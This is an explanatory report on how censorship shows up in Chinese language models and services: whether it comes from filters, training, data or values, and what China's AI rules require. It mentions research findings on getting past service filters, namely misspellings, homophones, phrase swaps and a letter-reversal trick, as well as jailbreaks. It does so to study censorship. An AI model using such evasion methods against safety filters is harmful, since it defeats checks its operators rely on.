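# Telling imposed content constraints apart from learned values in language models

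## Where a model's stance can come from

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi run on such models. They answer most questions, but on some subjects they decline, change the topic or repeat a government's account of events. A system's stance on a subject is the regular pattern of its replies, including refusals. The best-documented cases involve models from Chinese companies. Many of these models avoid questions about the night of 3–4 June 1989, when Chinese troops fired on civilians in Beijing while clearing pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square. Such a reply may reflect what the model values, as people often assume, but several other causes can produce exactly the same words.

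Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers shape how it responds to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two common post-training methods: further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The same methods can teach a model to solve equations and to refuse questions.

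Most people use a model through a service, which combines it with other software such as a chat window, web search and content filters. ChatGPT, for example, is a service built around models such as GPT-5. The operator of a service usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models without the developer's service. People may therefore use the same weights through the developer's app, its programming interface (API), another company's servers, or a computer at home.

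### Five systems, one reply

Suppose a user asks five systems what happened in Beijing in June 1989. Each replies that China has developed steadily since the 1980s, then offers to help with another topic.

A service filter, software that sits around the model, can discard an accurate account the model has written and show the user a stock reply instead. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) reports a real case from a test of twenty models on company annual reports. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 purely financial questions as "high risk" when Spörer used Moonshot's own interface, but answered all 20 when he sent the identical requests through a third-party proxy. Eight of the questions concerned Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. If the weights had produced these refusals,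 Kimi should have refused through the proxy too, assuming that the proxy did reach the same model.

In another system, the developer used training instead of a filter. It gathered questions on forbidden subjects, paired each with a polite change of topic, and trained the model on the pairs. This is called refusal training, and it isn't specific to Chinese models or political topics. Commercial models generally learn to decline requests for help with a bomb in much the same way. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, therefore separates "global" censorship, which R1 shares with models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini, from "local" censorship, which R1 shows and the others do not. This comparison identifies refusals that reflect one owner's policy, but it doesn't show how the owner carried out that policy, since either a filter or training can produce a local refusal.

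A developer can also train a model to give steered answers, which follow an official line, leave out key facts or state false ones instead of refusing. For a model trained this way, the sentence about steady development is simply its answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses the term "hard" censorship for refusals and placeholder replies, and "soft" censorship for answers that omit or suppress notable elements. Soft censorship is easy to miss. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put politically sensitive questions in Chinese to four open-weight models, and human reviewers coded 32 replies from each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B refused nothing and framed 94% of its replies as party propaganda. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 12% and was accurate in 88%. Judged only by refusals, GLM would seem the more restricted of the two.

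In the fourth system, nobody trained the model on the question. It learned from censored Chinese text that often mentions the economic growth of the period but rarely the shootings. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call this effect censorship bias, in which a model trained on text shaped by deletion, alteration and self-censorship may be less likely to reflect views that the state prohibits. Such text is more likely to slant the model's answer than to leave it with no information about the shootings. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, point out that training sets are so large that excluding every objectionable passage is effectively impossible.

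The last system has a value disposition. Its model tends to avoid accounts that might discredit any government. It gives the same sort of reply about Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and it softens similar passages when a teacher asks for help editing a history lesson. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini may also have some broad tendency, since it evaded 59% of Frank's Chinese questions although Microsoft has no party line to defend. Frank reads that model's refusals as general caution, because provocative wording triggers them and neutral questions on the same topics do not. A small model might also evade questions because it lacks the facts to answer them.

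Real systems mix these causes. Ablove and colleagues explain that refusal training is unreliable and users have found many ways around it, so a company with legal duties would add filters even to a model that already has this training.

### Where, how far and why

Disputes about such replies tend to mix up three questions, one of which is where the constraint is located. A filter is outside the weights, while the other four causes change the weights themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the serving software applies only to that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. A system prompt involves both locations. Its text stays with the operator, but it works only because post-training has taught the model to follow instructions. Outside observers often cannot tell which layer is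 responsible. Liu and colleagues tested ten models and counted blocks by a platform's content review as refusals, and they acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of the filter from those of the weights.

Refusal training may cover little beyond a list of topics, or it may spill over onto questions that merely look similar. A disposition also extends to cases that no list mentions, so breadth alone proves little. Six of the 20 questions that Moonshot's interface refused in Spörer's test concerned Nintendo, whose annual report contains nothing politically sensitive. The filter had blocked more than it was meant to, and no principle connects video games with Xi Jinping's speeches. Breadth is evidence of a value only if the extra cases have something in common that the value would explain.

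A constraint may come from a law, a company's own policy or the data, and a model's behaviour is a poor guide to which. Liu and colleagues note that comparing models by their developers' home country does not separate the effects of regulation from those of training data, model design and post-training choices. They found that Chinese models often refuse to help with criticism of a government even when the request does not involve organising other people. They suggest that developers may block too much because blocking too little has worse consequences for them, that safety training on related harms may have spilled over, or that the make-up of the training text may be responsible. Their experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

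A constraint can be both imposed and learned, because "imposed" describes its cause and "learned" describes its location. China's rules require providers of generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company can meet a demand like that with a filter, training or both. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, describes Chinese restrictions as mandated by law and implemented by providers through both training procedures and API filtering. If a model learned from censored text, nobody imposed anything on the model itself, but a state had restricted what the people who wrote that text could say.

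A tendency can be a value even if a developer imposed it, as when a developer trains a model to be honest. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. They found that the advanced models clustered in a narrow region of the ten value dimensions they measured, and they attribute this clustering directly to how developers align their models. If deliberate training disqualified a tendency, few of the tendencies people call a model's values would count as values.

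### When a tendency counts as a value

An evaluator can define a value disposition as a tendency that predicts a model's choices in cases its training did not specifically target. This definition concerns behaviour and does not depend on whether a model feels or wants anything. It has a precedent in the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's 1984 account of desire, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out. On that account, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The account therefore requires beliefs as well as desires, and whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets that dispute aside and examines whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. It often did not for early models, but highly capable ones behave coherently enough that it does.

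Zhang and colleagues define a model's values a little differently, as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows in its judgments across diverse contexts. Stability matters because the same model can give different answers to the same subjective question on repeated runs, so they put 150,000 queries to each model to find the centre around which its answers varied. But stability is not enough to tell a constraint from a value. A model thoroughly trained to refuse questions about June 1989 will change the subject every time, however the question is phrased, and we can't infer from this how it behaves on topics the training didn't target. That is why a tendency must also hold in untargeted cases to count as a value.

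Evaluators also need to rule out instructions as the source of a model's stance. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five personas, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", supplied as text before the task. The persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the models' value-alignment scores. The underlying model accounted for the other 21%, which is the part that could reflect a disposition. A tendency that an evaluator sees under a single system prompt may therefore come mostly from the prompt.

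In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn a user's values or the surface features that accompany them. They gave models between 5 and 40 examples of a user's choices, in which a value was always paired with a feature of style. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that serves justice and uses informal language. The test question then swapped the pairing, so that avoiding harm came with informal language and justice with formal. A model that had learned the value rather than the style should choose the option that avoids harm. Across nine models, the choice matched the user's value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the figure, but it stayed below 50%.

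This experiment measured what models infer about a user from examples in the prompt, so the 30% doesn't estimate how deep their own trained tendencies go, but the same design can be applied to refusals. In a developer's refusal examples, "concerns June 1989" and "embarrasses a government" nearly always occur together. A model trained narrowly to refuse the topic should tend to avoid a question about the weather in Beijing on 4 June 1989, which embarrasses no government, and answer one about Kent State, which does embarrass a government. A model with a broad disposition to avoid embarrassing governments should do the reverse.

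### What depends on the source

For someone deciding whether to use one of the five systems, the shared reply matters less than what comes with it.

| Source of the reply | Does it follow the weights? | What removes it | What to expect on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service filter | No | Another route to the same model | Blocks wherever the filter's triggers appear; no forecast about the model itself |
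| Refusal training | Yes | Retraining or altering the weights | Refusals on the listed topics and close look-alikes |
| Training towards steered answers | Yes | Retraining or altering the weights | The official line wherever training supplied one |
| Pretraining text | Yes | Supplying the missing facts, in training or with the question | Gaps and tilts wherever censors thinned the text |
| Value disposition | Yes | Retraining that reaches well beyond one topic | Similar choices about other countries and in other tasks |

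A company that downloads the weights of the filtered system gets a model that will discuss 1989 freely. If it downloads the model with refusal training, it gets the refusals too, but it can try to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights after release, and that the safeguards in such models are easier to remove. How hard it is to restore the missing answers depends on what knowledge remains in the weights. Frank argues that post-training mostly changes how a model expresses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. If that is right, the facts about 1989 may be recoverable from a model that learned to steer, but they would have to be added to a model whose training text never included them.

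The forecasts differ just as much. Suppose the company wants a model to summarise foreign news or screen complaints about public officials. The filtered system's reply about Beijing doesn't help predict how the model will do this work, and a narrow trained refusal helps little more. Only the disposition gives reason to expect the same slant there. A steered model might also show it, but only if its training covered those subjects.

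A refusal can come from the model's weights, the service around it, or both, so finding one cause may not rule out the other. If the refusal disappears when the model is accessed by another route, as Kimi's did, the service was producing it. A refusal that persists on a downloaded copy shows that something in the weights is enough to cause it, but the developer's own service may still have a filter that blocks the same question before it reaches the model.

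## What China's rules require and where developers can comply

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in China is legally responsible for what the chatbot generates. It can meet some of its duties with a service filter. Other duties apply to the training data or the model's unfiltered output, and meeting those changes the weights. The rules therefore help predict whether a constraint will be in the filter or the weights, but they can't show where a particular company put it.

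### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA archives in an unofficial English translation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A bank whose chatbot serves only its own staff, for example, is exempt. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, trace this exemption in *平衡与发展* to public comments on an earlier draft. They think it greatly lightens the burden on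 companies still developing a model.

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It also prohibits content including incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The English translation omits the verb for this list, which in the Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), is 不得生成, "must not generate". A filter that deletes finished answers seems to be an acceptable way to comply, at least in part, because the article concerns the provision and use of a service, and a later article accepts stopping transmission and removing content as remedies. Read literally, however, "must not generate" would make such a filter inadequate, because the model has already generated the prohibited text.

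Neither Article 4 nor any other article mentions June 1989, Taiwan or Xi Jinping, so each developer has to decide which questions might lead to an answer that harms the nation's image. Article 9 also makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't blame the model for a bad answer. Vague categories and strict responsibility give a company good reason to block too much. Liu and colleagues offered this as one explanation for the broad refusals they found.

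Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to promptly stop generating or transmitting it, or remove it, then correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If a chatbot writes a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence, for example, the provider can block similar replies within minutes by changing its filter, and later train the next version of the model to refuse such requests. The same restriction may therefore start in the service's filter and later be trained into the model's weights, so a test of the downloaded model would give different results before and after the retraining.

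Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The draft had required every provider to complete an assessment before launch, according to the Library of Congress (2023). *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, lists events that can oblige an internet service to carry out an assessment, such as a marked rise in users or the spread of unlawful information that its existing safeguards failed to prevent. The provider then submits its report to the internet regulator or the police. Inspectors may also ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with prosecution where a crime has occurred.

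### What the national standard adds

The numerical limits are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, rather than in the Measures. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but according to its introduction it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

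An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A high score on the full list is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles political content.

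**Training data.** Before collecting data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers every listed risk except the last two, the developer must not use the source. It repeats the check after collection and must then filter all remaining data with methods such as keywords, classification models and human spot checks. For each type of data, such as text or images, human reviewers examine at least 4,000 items and should find at least 96% of them acceptable. An automated check of at least 10% of the data should find 98% acceptable.

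The source limit excludes whole sources, while the filter removes individual items. If the developer judges that 4% of a news site's articles harm the national image, the site passes the source check, but the filter should still remove those articles. If the share is 6%, the developer can't use any of the site, including its sports pages. Either way, the pretraining data contains less political criticism, even if nobody trains the model to refuse questions. The 96% and 98% thresholds also allow some prohibited text to remain, as Ablove and colleagues would expect.

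**The model's own output.** The standard requires at least 90% of the model's answers to a set of test questions to be free of all 31 risks. It defines the tested content as what the model outputs directly, without further processing, so deleting bad answers afterwards can't raise the score. This is the clearest requirement that a developer can't meet with an output filter. A system prompt might still help, since an answer written under standing instructions is also direct output. The definition doesn't specify whether the assessor should test the model with or without the provider's usual prompt.

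The question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others. Human reviewers and an automated check must each assess the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must pass in each assessment. A refusal, a harmless change of subject and an answer that follows the official line all pass, because they contain none of the listed risks.

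**Refusals.** The developer must make the model refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or are obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer all others. The assessor uses one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse, and draws at least 300 from each. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

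The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. So a developer can't pass by training a model to refuse every question about Chinese politics. If a question in this bank invites criticism of the government, the model has to answer without harming the nation's image, and the safest way to do that is to give a steered answer. Many questions in the bank won't create this pressure, since a model can explain accurately how the National People's Congress works without offending anyone. The standard also doesn't provide sample answers. Still, these paired targets may be one reason a model such as Qwen2.5-7B refused nothing in Frank's test but gave mostly propaganda. Qwen2.5-7B came out before this standard, but the standard's 2024 predecessor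 already included the same two question banks.

The keyword library should contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer chooses how to divide the other 7,500. The standard doesn't list the words. It recommends updating the library at least once a week and the question banks at least once a month. Restrictions on recent events are likely to appear in filters first, because a company can add a new scandal to its keyword filter the same day, while changing the model's weights takes another round of training.

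The keyword and question-bank figures, the refusal thresholds, and the 96% and 98% data thresholds are all in an appendix headed "for reference". The 5% source limit and the 90% output threshold are in the main text.

#### How much a pass mark proves

These averages can hide a complete failure on one subject. In a bank of exactly 2,000 questions with the minimum 50 on separatism, a model that gave prohibited answers to all 50 and acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5%, well above the 90% mark. The refusal test has the same weakness. In a 500-question bank with 20 questions on separatism, a model that refused all but those 20 would refuse 96% and pass.

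A developer can therefore meet the standard's numerical targets with a model that freely discusses a banned subject, then use a filter to block the subject in its own service. So a downloaded model may discuss Taiwanese independence even though its developer followed the rules, and a model that refuses may do so even though the targets didn't require it.

#### The 2024 predecessor

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, already contained the 5% source limit, the 31 risks, the 10,000 keywords and the question banks. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) reproduces it in translation. CSET notes in its introduction to the original translation that some of the risks are widely recognised abroad, while guidelines on answering questions about Chinese politics and history are specific to China's tightly censored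 internet.

The earlier document, TC260-003, was stricter in some respects. It barred developers from training on information that China's internet rules block, and required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose one that had been through filing. The 2025 standard has neither requirement. TC260-003 also required providers to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets the provider set the number. But the 2025 standard adds a requirement that models running on phones and other devices have a security module, which checks generated content against a keyword library and updates that library when the device is online. A phone can therefore come with a filter, but someone who downloads only the model's weights does not get the module.

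### Which duties leave the choice open

The table matches the main duties to the layers where a developer can meet them.

| Duty | Layers where a developer can meet it | What the developer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent prohibited content (Measures, Article 4) | Training data, post-training, service filter | The layer and the method |
| Use lawful data and improve its quality (Measures, Article 7) | Training data | The method |
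| Act on illegal output (Measures, Article 14) | Service filter at once, post-training afterwards | The tools, and how far to retrain |
| Exclude sources above 5% and filter the rest (standard) | Training data | The filtering method |
| Keep 90% of unfiltered output free of listed risks (standard) | Training data, post-training, possibly a system prompt | The mix, but not an output filter alone |
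| Refuse some questions and answer the others (standard) | Post-training, possibly an input filter | Whether a filter counts is unclear |
| Check what users enter and suspend repeat offenders (standard) | Service filter | The detection method and the threshold |
| Check output on phones and other devices (standard) | Filter on the device | The technology, such as keywords |

Article 4 leaves the most freedom, because it bans an outcome without prescribing a method. The standard narrows this choice considerably, since a company that followed all of it would have to work on the training data, train or instruct the model to produce acceptable output, and screen what users type. The rights group HRIC (2026) likewise argues that political requirements are increasingly part of how companies design AI systems, as well as how they operate them.

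The refusal test is the hardest to assign. The standard refers to "the model's refusal rate", which suggests a test of the weights, but its definition of unprocessed output covers generated content and does not mention refusals. If an input filter stops a question before the model receives it, an assessor could count that as a refusal by the service or insist on testing the model alone. A company could pass the first kind of assessment with a good filter and a fairly permissive model, but to pass the second it would have to train the refusals into the weights or put them in the system prompt.

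Even where developers must train the model to comply with a rule, the rule doesn't determine what kind of tendency results. A developer could meet the 90% mark by training narrowly on the subjects in its own question bank, or by training the model to avoid political controversy in general. Article 4's reference to "values" doesn't settle this either, because the tests check answers to known types of questions and include no comparison with other countries, such as the question about Kent State.

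### Filing and enforcement

Filing has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The total rose by another 497 in the next ten months, reaching 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the regulator's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026).

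Another 955 applications and features had registered with local offices by the same date. These products call a filed model directly, for example through its programming interface, and must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The displayed name is useful to evaluators because two apps that name the same model should offer two routes to the same weights, like the two routes in Spörer's test of Kimi.

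The authorities also run enforcement campaigns under the name "Clear and Bright". China Daily's *China launches special crackdown on abuse of AI technology* (2025) reported in April, at the launch of that year's campaign on AI, that it would last three months and have two phases, the first of which included removing unauthorised AI applications. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that by June regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 products, removed over 960,000 items of content and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. It describes the campaign as aimed at deepfakes, voice cloning and unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the regulator enforces its AI rules, but they are poor evidence of pressure on chatbots' political answers.

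The first phase of the 2026 campaign began in April and targeted platforms with weak review and filtering, companies that had not filed their models, data poisoning (planting misleading material in training data), and missing labels. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 14,000 products and 26,000 accounts, the removal of more than six million items, and the withdrawal of nine open-source datasets. These totals don't separate political content from other violations.

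The same report describes what individual companies did in response. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of content against digital fingerprints. Zhipu built a separate model to review conversations, including ones in which a user's purpose changes over several turns. DeepSeek added checks for abnormal samples to its data collection and preparation, to stop hidden manipulation of its models. Alibaba's and Zhipu's measures operate outside the model and would not follow a downloaded copy, while DeepSeek's could affect the model's weights. Xinhua selected these examples to show companies cooperating, and they don't fully describe any company's system.

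Newer rules mostly address particular kinds of service. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists several from the spring of 2026, including procedures for ethics reviews, a draft on digital humans, and measures on AI services that imitate a human personality. The personality measures took effect on 15 July. Like the 2023 Measures, they apply to services for the public in China, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They impose content requirements and safety assessments on companion chatbots and similar products (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

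The December 2025 draft of these measures called on providers to use datasets that conform to core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The national standard, by contrast, specifies what developers should remove from training data. A model trained on the kind of dataset the draft describes could learn an official outlook from examples, without any training to refuse.

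### Weights released abroad

The Measures do not mention weights or downloads, so their effect on models released abroad depends on how one reads the definition of a service. In the simplest case, a German company runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers for German customers. The Measures do not apply because the company offers nothing to the public in mainland China. If it opened the service to mainland users, Article 20 would allow the Chinese regulator to call for "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking access.

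A Chinese developer that also offers the same model in China must make its domestic service comply, and the standard's tests of unfiltered output give it reason to change the weights. Neither the Measures nor the standard requires it to publish those same weights abroad. It could train a less restricted version for foreign users, but training and testing two versions costs more than one. If it releases the domestic version everywhere, users in Germany get restrictions that Chinese law does not require for them.

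The law is less clear about a developer that only publishes weights and runs no public service in China. The exemption for research and development seems to cover this developer, since weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, and Article 22 defines providers as those who use the technology to provide a generation service. But that definition includes programming interfaces "and other means", and people in mainland China may be able to download the weights. If one of them builds a public chatbot with the weights, that person becomes a provider, but it is harder to say whether the original developer does too.

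China's separate deep synthesis rules, which cover AI-generated media, make the answer less certain. Han Kun (2023) interprets them as requiring both the companies that run the finished service and those that supply the underlying model or algorithm to file. A developer whose published weights power someone else's Chinese chatbot might count as a supplier, but the firm doesn't address developers who post the weights and have no further contact with users. The nine datasets withdrawn in 2026 show that regulators do act against openly published AI material, though those were datasets rather than models.

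A national AI law could settle the matter. On 31 July 2026, an official of China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on one and said that Chinese models had passed ten billion downloads worldwide, TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports. The agency repeated the promise on 3 November, when China still had no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In the meantime, a cautious developer may restrict the weights it publishes even if the Measures don't require it to.

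## Filters around the model

A service filter leaves traces in the data that a company's server sends to the user's browser, so outsiders can study it without access to the weights. Ablove and colleagues used these traces to find where five Chinese services block questions: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger a block, each in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). In March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each service five times, with web search available and a new chat for every question, producing about 6,000 conversations. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the servers to compare what each server sent with what appeared on the screen.

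### Where a service can block a question

A service can use an input filter to check a user's question before doing anything else. When the researchers asked Kimi "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified Chinese, its input filter blocked the question. In such cases, Kimi's server returns an error naming a content filter, and Kimi neither searches nor answers. The same question in Traditional Chinese got past the input filter.

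Next, the service may search the web and pass the results to the model. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after announcing what it would search for, before it sent any results. Kimi often stopped after the results had arrived. In one test, the researchers asked Kimi who "knat nam" was and told it to reverse the letters of each word. The question got past the input filter, but Kimi then searched for Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, and blocked the conversation once it had the results. When Kimi stops this late, the links are already on the user's machine. In an example from the slides of the team's Censored Planet Lab, a question about mass surveillance in China produced only a content warning on the screen, but the browser had received links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*.

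The last check happens while the model is writing and the server is forwarding each piece of text to the browser. Asked about China's leader, Qwen named Xi Jinping and mentioned his influence within the Communist Party. The browser received the whole answer, but the user saw a warning about inappropriate content instead. DeepSeek withdrew its answers to the same question in at least four of the five runs in every language.

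### How often the services blocked, and how consistently

All five services blocked some questions on input and some answers on output, but in very different proportions. The table counts each language version as a separate question.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most frequent point of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
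| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by filters, not replies in which the model itself declined or gave the official line, so these figures don't rank the services by how freely they discuss politics. The team noticed 57 replies in which the model itself seemed to refuse, 36 of them from DeepSeek and 11 from Doubao.

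When DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen or Doubao blocked a question on input, it did so in all five runs. Output filters removed answers to 349 questions, counted across services and languages, but did so in every run for only 29 of them. This is probably because an input filter checks the same text on every run, while an output filter checks an answer whose wording changes. Trained refusals also varied, appearing in three runs out of five on average. A block that occurs in every run therefore suggests an input filter, but an intermittent one could come from an output filter or from the model.

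Language also affected which questions were blocked. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions on input in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty in English that it usually answered in full in Chinese. The user's location seems to have mattered less, since smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed the same blocking methods and similar consistency.

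### What a withdrawn answer reveals

Answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were, on average, nearly as long as answers they let through. A language model can only add text, so it can't take back a paragraph that the browser has already received. When a model refuses, it writes the refusal as its answer, and the server reports that the answer ended normally. When DeepSeek's service withdrew an answer the model had written, other software removed it, and the server gave a content filter as the reason for stopping.

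Doubao is harder to classify because its service cut answers off partway through and added "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which could pass for the model's own words. The researchers counted these cases as blocks because the server also sent a notice suggesting a change of subject.

When a filter withdraws an answer, the evaluator learns that the weights can produce that text, at least some of the time. The answer still may not be candid, because a filter may react to a sensitive name even in a reply that follows the official line. An evaluator learns even less about the weights from an input block, since the model never answered the question.

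A filter can contain a language model that evaluates the meaning of an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model, describes a filter of this kind. The system first compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with eleven standards on matters such as violence, privacy and investment advice. One standard requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. V3 lists any standards the answer violates, and the system then decides whether to withdraw the exchange.

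Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* reports tests of DeepSeek in November 2025 with hundreds of questions about labour rights. Answers about strikes often remained, while answers about independent unions disappeared. Gazzetta concludes that DeepSeek blocks certain meanings whatever the wording. The article often attributes the blocking to "the model", but it describes answers that appear and then vanish, and Gazzetta itself infers a separate moderation layer. Its findings are therefore evidence about DeepSeek's service, but only weak evidence about the weights.

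The examples don't fully support the conclusion, even as an account of the filter. One blocked passage mentions "regime collapse", while its permitted counterpart compares social pressure to a slow-cooked Cantonese soup. A keyword list could tell those two apart. Gazzetta gives no counts, and it recommends swapping particular phrases to get past the filter. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked on input contained a combination of terms that was enough to trigger the filter. They got all of these questions through with misspellings or similar-sounding characters. DeepSeek's published design could produce both patterns, since it uses keywords to select the conversations that V3 then judges.

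### Comparing two routes to the same weights

An evaluator can also detect a filter without reading any traffic, by putting the same questions to the official service and to a downloaded copy of the model:

*D* = refusal rate on the official service − refusal rate for the same weights run locally

Blocks and the model's own refusals both count as refusals here. If the two routes differ only in the filter, *D* is the share of questions that the filter blocked and the model would have answered.

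DeepSeek could switch off its own filter, so its report gives a clean comparison. The test used 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. R1 rejected 5.6% of them without the filter and 27.3% with it, so *D* is 21.7 percentage points. V3 rejected 8.1% without the filter and 25.4% with it, a difference of 17.3 points. Unsafe answers from R1 fell by only 16.7 points, so the other 5 points of added refusals replaced answers that the grader had considered safe.

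*D* depends heavily on the questions. DeepSeek repeated the test with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. R1 alone rejected 1.9% and the service rejected 87.3%, which raised *D* to 85.4 points with the same model and filter. None of these figures predicts *D* for questions about Chinese politics.

*D* can also be small when a filter blocks many questions. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 questions, the model alone would refuse 30, and 25 questions are in both groups. The service refuses 45 and the local copy 30, so *D* is only 15 points. Comparing the routes question by question doesn't remove this overlap, but it shows which refusals the service added. Repeated runs help detect filters that act inconsistently. If an output filter catches an answer 40% of the time, one attempt has a 60% chance of missing the filter, but five attempts have only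 about an 8% chance of all missing it.

The magazine WIRED made an early comparison of this kind in January 2025, soon after R1's release. It tested DeepSeek's app, R1 hosted by Together AI, and a version running on a WIRED computer. The most obvious censorship disappeared outside the app, but some bias remained. The full R1 is too large for an ordinary computer, so people who run it at home usually use one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. These models have different weights, so differences between their answers and the app's can't be attributed to the filter alone.

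The method also needs published weights. When Ablove and colleagues tested the models, DeepSeek had released the weights for V3 but Alibaba had not released those for Qwen2.5-Max, so the researchers could learn what Qwen's filter was doing only from the traffic.

### What can spoil the comparison

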